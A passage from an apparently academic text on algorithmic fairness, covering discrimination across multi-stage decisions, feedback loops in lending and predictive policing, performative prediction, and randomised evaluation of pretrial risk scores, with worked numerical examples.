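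Decisions for different purposes can also interfere with one another. Suppose a woman and a man are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for the woman's attention 60% of the time and the man's 10% of the time, because she is more likely to buy, and it always outbids the employer. The woman then sees the job advertisement 32% of the time and the man 72%, even though the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that conflicts like this are possible for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, whatever rule settles competing bids. They also cite Lambrecht and Tucker's study of how high demand for some groups' attention can skew the delivery of advertising intended to be gender-neutral.

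The platform could instead toss a coin to decide which advertiser may bid. Both people would then see the job advertisement 40% of the time, though more advertising slots would stay empty. If the employer bids more for women, men and women may see the advertisement equally often because it reaches more women without children. The household seller may still outbid the employer for mothers. Comparing results only by gender would not reveal the mothers' disadvantage, and the employer may not be allowed to ask who is a parent.

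### Screeners and investigators in Michigan

Michigan's child protection service, where people make two decisions in sequence, provides real-world evidence on composition. A hotline screener decides whether a report needs an investigation. If it does, a local investigator visits the family and decides whether to seek foster care for the child. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) measured the unwarranted disparity at each step by comparing black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment if left at home.

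Nobody can observe that potential for a child in foster care, so the researchers estimated it by extrapolating across staff, as Arnold and colleagues did across judges. The hotline gives each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices rotate most cases among investigators, so staff are assigned almost at random. The researchers did not have to extrapolate far, because only 2% of calls led to foster care. They used 206,570 calls from 2017 to 2019 and 244,576 investigations from 2008 to 2019.

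| Black children compared with white children with the same potential for maltreatment | Gap | Gap relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated after a call | 5.0 points | 8% |
| Placed in foster care after an investigation | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Placed in foster care after a call | 1.1 points | 55% |

The share of the final gap due to screeners depends on whether one removes the screeners' disparity or the investigators' disparity first. Screeners sent 63% of calls about black children and 58% of calls about white children to investigators. Investigators then placed 4.2% of the black children and 3.0% of the white children they investigated. The 5 extra investigations per 100 calls about black children lead to 0.15 extra placements at the white placement rate or 0.21 at the black one, which is 17% or 23% of the raw gap. After accounting for maltreatment potential, Baron and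 colleagues attribute 13% or 19% of the gap to screeners, depending on the order, and the rest to investigators.

A reform that eliminated only the investigators' disparity could therefore leave up to a fifth of the gap. These shares may differ elsewhere. In Allegheny County, the removal gap fell by about half after the county introduced a tool only for screeners.

The gap was much wider for children who would have been at risk at home. Among them, 7.9% of black children and 3.9% of white children entered foster care, a gap of 4 points, compared with about 0.5 points among other children. Only about one child in seven was at risk, so this group accounts for roughly half of the overall gap. Investigators increased the disparity for children at risk. The researchers say investigators mitigated the screeners' disparity for children not at risk. That seems too strong, because investigators still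 placed 2.9% of the black children and 2.1% of the white children in this group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Most investigators were white, and white investigators were less likely to remove white children at risk than black children at risk. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved the later lives of children whose placement depended on which investigator they got. If so, this disparity may harm the white children who are left in danger. The researchers estimate that lowering black children's placement rate to match white children's would increase the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%.

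The result depends on using a new investigation within six months as a proxy for maltreatment. If people report black families too readily, this proxy overstates black children's risk, and the true disparity is probably larger than the estimate. Other measures, such as later investigations that confirmed maltreatment, gave similar results.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

An investigator may treat two families with identical files differently, or treat two files alike when an earlier decision has made one family's file look worse. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) call the first direct discrimination. They define systemic discrimination as the disparity at one decision that results from direct discrimination at others. Total discrimination is the sum of the two, measured among people who entered the system with the same qualifications.

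In one of their examples, a nurse notes each patient's risk of cancer, and a doctor reads the notes and decides whom to screen. Suppose 100 black and 100 white patients have the same medical histories.

| Risk in the nurse's notes | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 | 30 |
| Low | 40 | 60 |

The doctor screens white patients whose noted risk is medium or high, but black patients only if it is high, so 60 white patients and 10 black patients get screened, a total gap of 50. If the doctor applied the white patients' rule to everyone, 40 black patients would be screened. The remaining gap of 20 is systemic, and the other 30 is direct. Applying the black patients' rule to everyone would instead make 10 of the gap systemic and 40 direct, so the split depends on the order, as it did in Michigan.

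In a field experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively black names. Among experienced applicants, the difference was only 4 points. But experience itself raised callbacks by 10 points, and applicants who get fewer first jobs have less of it. The researchers estimate that systemic discrimination made up about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring. Because fictitious applicants can't gain experience, this estimate combines the callback rates with a survey of hiring managers and counts of local vacancies.

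Their second experiment used recommendation letters that a language model had written for identical résumés with male or female names. Hiring managers assigned a 21% higher wage to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the women also had letters written for men, the difference was no longer significant. The usual experiment, which changes only the name on an otherwise identical application, would have found little discrimination.

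How much discrimination such a study finds depends on which step the researcher starts from. A researcher who starts with the doctor takes the nurse's notes as given. Even one who starts earlier, with the nurse, takes the patient's history as given, even if past discrimination affected what patients know about their families' illnesses.

### When an optimiser follows a predictor

Some organisations feed predictions into a program that divides a budget. In *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, Osei (2026) studies the case where the program must give two groups equal benefits but can only use predicted benefits.

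Suppose it divides one unit of money between two people, one from each group. Let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the predicted benefits per unit, and y₁ and y₂ the true ones. Equal predicted benefits require the first person to get a share s = ŷ₂/(ŷ₁ + ŷ₂) and the second to get the rest, which leaves a true gap of

$$s\,y_1-(1-s)\,y_2.$$

If both predictions are 10, each person gets half. If the true values are 12 and 8, the actual benefits are 6 and 4, although the predicted gap was zero. If both predictions were 20% too high, the errors would cancel out and do no harm.

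In simulations with larger populations, the average true gap grew with prediction error and then levelled off, but it did not shrink as the population grew. The program favours people with high predictions, and a disproportionate share of those predictions are too high. Members of a group with lower average outcomes need a larger error to reach the same prediction, so their true benefits fall further short of what was predicted.

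Osei also tested the method on census data, using income as the benefit and leaving race out of the predictor. Without a fairness constraint, the true gap between white and black people in California averaged $19,112. Requiring equal predicted benefits reduced it to $6,577, about 34% of the original gap. In Texas, 36% remained. These percentages are only illustrative, because few real programmes would give the most to people with the highest incomes and because a predictor that used race might leave a smaller gap.

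Osei contrasts this analysis with a method by Wang and Chen, also from 2026, that trains the predictor for accuracy and fair allocation at the same time. The method departs from the advice to predict accurately and then decide fairly, because a prediction error that hardly affects accuracy can still change who gets the money.

### Whether a later step should correct an earlier one

A stage that looks unfair alone can make the whole process fairer. In the first hiring example, the company could equalise the final numbers by hiring 59% of the group B interviewees instead of 42.5%. Bower and colleagues give an example with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, 20 interviews and 2 jobs. Tripling minority applicants' chances relative to the majority's, at either the interview or the hiring stage, produces the same expected result of 1.5 majority hires and 0.5 minority hires.

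But a company can only hire people it has interviewed. If only one or two people from a minority get interviews, hiring them may not be enough. A later correction also usually helps different people from the ones the earlier step harmed. In the example, the group B applicants who unfairly missed an interview gain nothing when the company hires more of the group B applicants it did interview.

The person making the correction also has to know what went wrong. A doctor who knows that nurses understate black patients' risk can adjust for this when reading their notes. Bohren and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the information about one group is less precise rather than skewed, because reinterpreting it adds no information. Someone would have to collect better information. If the interview stage had correctly identified who was suitable, a correction at the hiring stage would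 create a disparity among equally suitable people.

Fixing the step that causes the disparity is therefore usually better, particularly when one organisation controls the whole process. When no single organisation does, a correction at a later step may be the only one available, and someone who tests that step alone could wrongly judge it unfair. For example, a doctor who partly compensates for biased notes will screen black patients more often than white patients with identical files. An auditor who examined only the doctor's decisions would find discrimination against white patients, even though black patients might still be screened less often than white patients with the same medical history.

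Sometimes nobody can see enough of the process to know whether a correction is needed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose hiring process has seven stages. The agency's analysts search for candidates by keyword and draw up shortlists, and employers then interview and choose. The employers don't report whom they hired, so the agency can measure the gap between men and women in its shortlists but can't tell whether employers narrow or widen it.

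## How decisions change the people and data that come next

Feedback is the effect of today's decisions on the people and data that a system handles later. Some decisions change people. A candidate who gets a job through Barcelona Activa gains experience, which the next employer will see on the candidate's CV, and a borrower who repays a loan becomes a better credit risk. Other decisions change only the records, as when police find more crime in a neighbourhood because they patrol it more. When a group's scores fall, a lender needs to know whether the group is worse off or the data has become less accurate.

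*Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides feedback further, by whether a decision affects who applies, what applicants are really like, the features that describe them, the outcome itself, or the data developers use to train the next model. For example, a default lowers a borrower's credit score whether or not it changes the borrower's ability to repay.

### When a loan hurts the borrower

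Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of lending. An applicant with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repaying adds c₊ points to the score, and defaulting changes it by c₋, a negative number. The expected effect of a loan on the borrower's score is

$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

Refused applicants keep the scores they had. If π(x) is the share of a group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, the group's average score changes by

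$$\Delta\mu=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Liu and colleagues call a positive change "improvement", no change "stagnation" and a negative change "active harm". They use "relative harm" for cases where a group does worse than it would have if the bank had only maximised profit.

In the simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change is 225ρ(x) − 150, where ρ(x) is the chance that a borrower with score x repays, so it is positive only if that chance is above two-thirds. But if a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank can expect a profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%.

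| Chance of repayment | Borrower's score, on average | Bank, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 67% | Falls | Loses money |
| 67% to 80% | Rises | Loses money |
| Above 80% | Rises | Makes money |

A bank that wants only profit lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, so it can't lower any group's average score. A fairness rule that leads it to lend to people between 67% and 80% raises the group's average score. If the rule also leads it to lend to people below 67%, those loans lower the average, and enough of them will outweigh the gains from the other loans.

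Suppose group A has 900 applicants and group B has 100. Some applicants are good risks, with a 95% chance of repaying, and the rest are bad risks, with a 35% chance. Group A has 540 good risks (60%) and group B has 30 (30%). A profit-seeking bank lends only to the good risks, and group B's average credit score rises by 19 points. If demographic parity requires equal lending rates, the bank has to either refuse 270 good risks in group A or lend to 30 bad risks in group B. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, refusing the good risks would cost about 203 and lending to the bad risks about 68, so the bank makes the extra loans. The 30 extra borrowers lose an average of 71 points each, so group B's average score falls by 2 points instead of rising by 19.

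If a default costs 10, making the extra loans costs the bank about 185, while refusing the 270 people in group A costs about 122, so the bank refuses them. Parity no longer harms group B, but it doesn't help anyone in group B either.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern using score distributions and repayment rates for black and white Americans from a 2003 sample of 301,536 credit scores. Demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case. However, they also show that either criterion can be the more harmful one. In the invented example with a default cost of 4, equal opportunity would require about 40 loans to bad risks in group B, so it would do more damage than parity.

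The case for a fairness rule is stronger when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because the bank then lends the group too little to begin with. Liu and colleagues also suggest that, instead of comparing groups, a bank could maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. It would lend to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying as far as that limit allowed, and never to anyone below 67%. The bank would need to know how loans affect scores to do this.

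Later work extended the model to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes early simulations by D'Amour and others at Google, in which a lender that met equal opportunity in every round failed to meet it when the rounds were combined. Suppose a lender approves 50% of good borrowers in each group in the first year and 80% in the second. Group A has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 100 in both. Over the two years, the lender approves 72.5% of group A's good borrowers and 65% of group B's. An auditor could therefore find that the lender met equal opportunity in each year but not over the two years together.

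### Patrols and crime records

Feedback can mislead a predictor even when nobody's behaviour changes. Lum and Isaac found in a simulation that PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, would repeatedly send police in Oakland, California, to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

In their model, one officer covers two areas and visits one of them each day. The officer chooses at random, with odds that match the crimes recorded so far in each area. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, so area A should get 47.6% of them. But if A gets a share x of the patrols, its share of new records is

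$$\frac{x\,\lambda_A}{x\,\lambda_A+(1-x)\,\lambda_B},$$

where λ is the rate at which visits uncover crime. When patrols are evenly split, 47.6% of new records come from area A, which is correct. If the next patrols follow those records, area A has both less crime and fewer patrols to find it, so its share of new records drops to 45.2%, and then to 42.9%. If each round of patrols depended only on the previous round's records, the share would be below 10% after 24 rounds. The model counts all past records, so the change is slower, but Ensign and colleagues prove that area B eventually gets all the patrols. If the two areas have the *same* crime rate, the long-run split is random and depends on the records that the system started with.

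Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the department drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in area B. In general, it keeps records from each area in proportion to the patrols sent to the *other* one, so the two areas contribute records in the proportions

$$x\lambda_A(1-x)\;:\;(1-x)\lambda_B\,x\;=\;\lambda_A:\lambda_B.$$

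Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. The correct share of patrols for the first area was 56.7%. Without the correction, their model sent all the patrols there, but with it the share approached 56.7%. They also simulated PredPol for a year, 300 times. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs without the correction. Adding the correction still left them noisy, but centred on roughly the right value.

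Crimes reported by residents make the problem much smaller, because people can call the police even when no officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the first example, the paper's formula gives area A 46.4% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 47.6%. For the two areas of Oakland, it gives the first area about 60% instead of 56.7%. Complete runaway therefore requires a system that learns only, or almost only, from crimes that officers discover.

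Both the model and the remedy assume that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy may fail without this assumption. If officers in one area make arrests for conduct they would ignore in the other, discarding records according to patrol shares will not remove that bias. Residents of the heavily patrolled area would also have longer arrest records, which tools like COMPAS use to score people's risk.

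### Performative prediction

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to forecast. They write D(θ) for the population that results when an institution uses a predictor with settings θ. The performative risk is the predictor's average loss on that population:

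$$PR(\theta)=E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has lower risk when each is measured on the population that its own use produces. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would have lower risk on the population that the stable one produced. A developer who retrains a stable predictor on data from that population gets the same predictor back.

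The paper's biased-coin example also works for loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large types of applicant, who would repay 70% and 30% of the time on the same terms. The bank forecasts 50% plus θ for the first type and 50% minus θ for the second. It offers better terms to people with better forecasts, so the first type's actual chance of repaying rises by a fifth of θ and the second type's falls by the same amount.

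The bank first predicts repayment rates of 70% and 30% for the two types. Because of the new terms, people repay 74% and 26% of the time, so the bank retrains and predicts those figures. The forecasts settle at a stable point of 75% and 25%, where they match what happens. If most people of the second type belong to a protected group, the forecasts will pass a calibration test even though the bank's terms account for 10 points of the 50-point gap.

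The optimal forecasts are more extreme, at 83% and 17%. Actual repayment rates are then about 77% and 23%, so the forecasts are wrong by nearly 7 points. But the outcomes are more predictable, so the average squared error still falls, from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A developer who looks only for the smallest error may choose a predictor that exaggerates the differences between people and also increases them.

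Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the predictor have small enough effects on the population. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal predictors are close together, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which a stable predictor is arbitrarily far from the optimal one. Stability also doesn't guarantee fairness. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that seeking stability may increase bias, and describes a retraining method designed to protect underrepresented groups.

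### Can decisions remove the conflict between criteria?

The impossibility results apply when groups have different base rates, and performative decisions can change base rates. If decisions raised one group's base rate from 20% to 50%, matching the other group's, a score could have equal predictive values and equal error rates in both groups.

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, study this possibility with a model of hiring. An employer sees a noisy assessment of each worker and hires those who score above a threshold, which can differ between groups. Workers decide whether to improve their skills by comparing the cost, which can also differ between groups, with how much improving would raise their chance of being hired. New workers gradually replace old ones, until the skills of the whole workforce reflect the hiring policy. Somerstep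 and colleagues prove that an employer with enough flexibility in its policy can make the two groups equally productive in the long run and also satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive values.

The proof concerns only the end state. Until the groups reach it, their base rates still differ, and the employer still has to choose between fairness criteria. The result also requires the employer to have enough influence to change how people train, which is more plausible for a dominant employer than for one small firm among many, and the assessment to measure productivity equally well in both groups.

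Equality may not last, either. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models a college that admits strong candidates first and treats two identical groups alike. If the groups have 60 and 40 strong candidates and the college has 50 places, it admits 30 and 20, so every strong candidate has the same chance. When more of a group's members attend college, the group is likely to have more strong candidates in the next generation. Gaps between the groups repeatedly appear by chance and disappear, and they last longer when college has a larger effect on the next generation. If members of the group that is ahead also get a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts, a chance gap can become permanent. In these conditions, an institution needs to keep checking for disparities even after correcting one.

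### When the fairer policy is better for both sides

Liu and colleagues showed that a rule meant to help a group can harm it. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when, conversely, a policy that looks costly on old data turns out better for both the lender and the applicants. In their model, a lender gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and gives its own losses the remaining weight. Raising the weight on fairness never reduces the lender's losses on the old data. They let each policy change people's scores, then apply the same policy to the changed population.

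A loan to an applicant at the lender's break-even point neither makes nor loses money on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. So as long as repayment raises scores, lending to people just below the break-even point costs the lender little now and increases its later profits.

The conclusion depends on the kind of fairness. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, reduces the burden on the worst-off group and in this model never lowers any group's approval rate. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that giving it little or no weight is a mistake if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them, because some higher weight will be at least as good for both sides after deployment and better for at least one. Egalitarian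 fairness minimises the gap between groups, which a lender can also do by refusing more people from the advantaged group. In that case, the lender's gain on one group has to exceed its loss on the other for the same conclusion to hold.

They tested the Rawlsian version on credit data like those Liu and colleagues used. A default lowered a borrower's credit score by 150 points, and the lender's original threshold for black applicants was about 655.

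| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are too low | Threshold for black applicants at the lowest weight that is not too low |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change. But under egalitarian fairness, with repayment worth 75 points, the lender raised it from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. In that case, the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

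These comparisons count only the lender's results after scores have changed, not its losses on the first loans. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.2 on average on the first loan. If repaying raises that chance to 90%, the second loan earns 0.32 on average, including the 20% of cases in which the applicant defaults and gets no second loan, so the lender gains 0.12 overall. An applicant with a 70% chance costs 0.8 on the first loan and, if repaying raises the chance to 85%, earns the lender only 0.07 on the second. The lender loses money on this applicant overall, even though the later results show a gain. The theorem is therefore more convincing for small changes in the threshold than for a drop from 655 to 550.

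Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the lender's gains can come from harm to borrowers. In one simulation, default still lowered a borrower's score by 150 points, but repaying never raised it. Lending to more black applicants led many of them to default. The lender could then correctly refuse them, so its accuracy improved while their average chance of repaying fell. The apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers counted only profits and losses on loans the lender made. A lender that monitors only accuracy could mistake the harm it has done to borrowers for an improvement in its model.

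Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, also find that fairness can cost a lender less over many rounds than in one. They require the groups' average scores to end up close. In a single round, this can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the lender can close the gap at low cost by lending to people who are not yet profitable but whose scores would rise with a loan, like those between 67% and 80% in the earlier table.

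### How much depends on assumed dynamics

Nearly all these results rest on assumptions about how people respond to decisions. Pagan and colleagues object that proposed remedies "largely depend on ad hoc modeling assumptions". For example, Liu and colleagues chose the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 instead of estimating them from borrowers' histories.

Assumptions about how refusal affects a credit score can reverse the conclusion about whether a loan is better for an applicant than refusal. Liu and colleagues assume that refusal leaves the score unchanged, so a loan is better only if the chance of repayment is above 67%. In their main credit simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that refusal lowers the score by 50 points. With the same gains and losses from borrowing, the expected score change from a loan is 225ρ − 150, where ρ is the chance of repayment. This exceeds −50 when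 ρ is above 44%, so an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying is better off with the loan under the second assumption but not the first. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower a real credit score, but that the effect is small compared with a default.

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. The same static fairness criteria can reduce or increase inequality, depending on what causes people's qualifications to change. Its experiments use real datasets, but the changes over time are simulated. Models can also leave out important ways people respond to decisions. *Simulating Eutopia* criticises most research on long-term fairness for assuming that people do not change their behaviour, and for measuring gaps in predictions instead of later inequality. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population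 Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who stop applying after repeated refusals they consider unjust, though the data are synthetic.

The objection is a good reason not to use these models to predict what a parity rule would do in a particular credit market, but it doesn't show that a static test is enough. A single plausible counterexample shows that passing such a test doesn't guarantee a good result later, and Liu and colleagues provide several. Anyone who ignores feedback also makes an assumption about dynamics, which is that loans, jobs and arrests have no effect on the people who get them. That assumption is harder to believe than most of the models.

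Applying these results also requires different amounts of information. To use Ensign and colleagues' correction, a police department has to know where it sent its patrols, which it does, but it also has to trust that officers find crime at the true rate, and it may not. To maximise a group's average score, a lender has to know the effect of a loan at every score.

Some methods try to learn such effects from data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user cap the probability that it returns a classifier with an unfair long-term impact. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate delayed impact from the outcomes of earlier decisions and use the estimate to adjust later ones. Selective labels limit these methods too. A lender that has never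 lent to people with a 60% chance of repaying has no records of how loans affect them, and these are the people a fairness rule would most affect.

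## How to measure what a system does to decisions and outcomes

An institution can test a whole scoring system by using it in some randomly chosen cases and not in others, then comparing the decisions and what happens afterwards. Similarly, a lender can approve some applicants at random to learn how loans affect them.

### What to compare

For each defendant, let D(1) be the judge's decision with a risk score and D(0) the decision without one. Each equals 1 if the judge detains the defendant and 0 if the judge releases them. Let Y(1) be the outcome if the defendant is detained and Y(0) the outcome if they are released, with a value of 1 for a new offence. Researchers can observe only one of the two decisions and one of the two outcomes in each case, so they must compare averages across cases.

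The score's average effect on decisions is E[D(1) − D(0)], and its average effect on offending is E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))]. For groups A and B, the change in the detention gap is

$$\big(E[D(1)\mid B]-E[D(1)\mid A]\big)-\big(E[D(0)\mid B]-E[D(0)\mid A]\big).$$

Suppose judges detain 30% of group A and 40% of group B without a risk score, but 20% of group A and 34% of group B with one. Detention falls in both groups, but the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 14. A test set contains features, scores and past outcomes, so an analyst can use it to calculate accuracy or the share of each group above a cut-off, but not any of these four detention rates.

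### From prediction to intervention

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that organisations should normally judge a predictive system by whether it improves people's lives compared with the alternative. Adopting a predictor is a change of policy, because it changes how staff choose whom to help or detain, and spends money and staff time that the organisation could have used differently.

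The alternative to a system is what the institution would do without it, which Johnson and Zhang call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". In bail hearings, it is the judge's own discretion. In American housing programmes, it is often a list of priority categories that combine local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help. The comparison with this alternative matters for fairness because, as *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out, a score that fails a fairness test may still leave people no worse off than they would have been without it.

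An institution can also have more than one alternative to a complex model. The model might improve on unaided discretion but do no better than a simple checklist that costs much less. Liu, Raji and colleagues also cite Perdomo's theoretical finding that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing recipients more accurately.

Sometimes a prediction is enough to make a decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella's effect is obvious and carrying it doesn't change the weather. A doctor choosing a drug has to know how the drug will change the patient's health, and can't learn that from a forecast of how ill the patient will become.

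Many programmes treat the second kind of decision like the first. Suppose a court can supervise 100 defendants before trial. One group of 100 has a 60% chance of missing court, which supervision lowers to 55%. Another group of 100 has a 40% chance, which supervision lowers to 25%. Supervising the riskier group prevents 5 missed hearings, while supervising the other prevents 15. In symbols, the court can choose people for whom

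$$E[Y(0)\mid X]>t\qquad\text{or}\qquad E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X]>t,$$

where Y = 1 now means a missed hearing and Y(1) is the outcome under supervision. The first rule selects by risk and the second by benefit.

Cook County, Illinois, for a time recommended supervision for defendants according to their risk. Liu, Raji and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed hearings slightly more for riskier defendants, but that the reduction was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. Choosing defendants by how much supervision would reduce their missed hearings could therefore change the racial mix of people supervised, even if no one's risk changed. Liu, Raji and colleagues also describe a study by Black and colleagues of unemployed workers, in which the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much a worker gained from compulsory job services.

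Selecting by benefit isn't always right. Many people think the worst-off should come first even if others would gain more, and Liu, Raji and colleagues accept this as a reason to select by risk. Effects are also much harder to estimate than risks. The researchers argue that an institution should choose deliberately between need and benefit, rather than assume that the people at highest risk are those it can help most.

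### Dropout warnings and college advising

Predicting a problem is different from doing something about it, as an example from education shows. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, a 2023 study by Perdomo and others found that the system had weak or no effects on pupils' success. The study also found that information about schools and districts could direct help to pupils just as effectively as individual risk scores.

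A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University tested MAAPS, an advising programme that used data to guide advisers. The programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

The two studies differ in the age of the students, the kind of help and the strength of the research design, since the Wisconsin study had no random assignment. Comparing them therefore can't establish that predictions work when someone acts on them. The Georgia State trial also tested data and advising together. If advisers had given the same attention to students with low grades, the gain might have been 7 points or 2. To separate the two effects, a university would need a third group of students whose advisers had the same time but no predictions.

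Wisconsin's result does not hold for all such systems. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. However, in a large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool for choosing job programmes, the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, so the tool could do little to improve their decisions even though it was built to estimate benefit instead of risk.

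### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of how pretrial risk scores affect judges' decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed its early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores and recommendation for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then decided whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail.

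Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The early data cover 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Share required to pay cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |

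Overall, the score barely changed the judge's decisions, and missed court dates and new crimes also hardly changed. But the gap between men and women grew from 5.5 points to 12, while the gap between white and non-white men narrowed by about 1 point.

Because each group had so few people, these changes in the gaps each have a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction. The trial gives no sign that the score widened the racial gap among men, but it can't rule out an increase of 7 points. It included too few women to study race among them separately.

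### Principal fairness

A raw gap doesn't show whether the judge treated similar people differently. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, define similarity by how the decision would affect each person. With cash bail as D = 1 and a new offence as Y = 1, they divide people as follows:

- **Safe:** would not offend under either decision, so Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0.
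- **Preventable:** would offend only without cash bail, so Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1.
- **Risky:** would offend under either decision, so Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 1. This is possible because some people pay the bail and go home.

Decisions satisfy principal fairness if, within each of these classes, the chance of cash bail is the same for every protected group:

$$P(D=1\mid G,\,Y(1),\,Y(0))=P(D=1\mid Y(1),\,Y(0)).$$

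Equalized odds makes a similar comparison using the recorded outcome, which the decision may itself have changed. Suppose group A has 80 safe and 20 preventable defendants, and group B has 50 of each. A judge requires bail from 10% of the safe and 50% of the preventable defendants in both groups, which is fair by the definition above. The people with no recorded offence are the safe defendants and the preventable ones whom bail stopped from offending. Group A has 90 such people, 18 of whom had to pay bail, and group B has 75, 30 of whom had to pay. An analyst who compared them would find bail rates of 20% and 40%, and might wrongly accuse the judge of bias.

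Arnold and colleagues' measure of unwarranted disparity in New York also avoids this mistake, because it compares people by what they would do if released. Principal fairness goes further by separating people whom bail would stop from those it would not.

Nobody can observe a defendant's class, so Imai and colleagues had to estimate it. They assumed that cash bail never makes an offence more likely, although they note that the strain of raising the money might push someone into crime. They also assumed that the recorded features included everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. This is doubtful, because the judge also read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. When the researchers allowed for some hidden information of this kind, the results were largely similar, but the estimates for women became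 much less certain.

For missed court dates, an estimated 67% of people were safe, 13% preventable and 20% risky. With the score, the judge seemed to become more lenient towards women in every class and, when the outcome was violent crime, harsher towards men outside the safe class. The gap between the judge's treatment of men and women in the same class therefore grew, and for violent crime the increase was statistically significant outside the safe class. The score had no significant effect on racial differences among men.

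The result for sex is only suggestive, since 109 people in the dataset committed a new violent crime and few of them were women. The score did not use sex, but the judge may have responded to the score differently for men and women.

### The judge, the score or both

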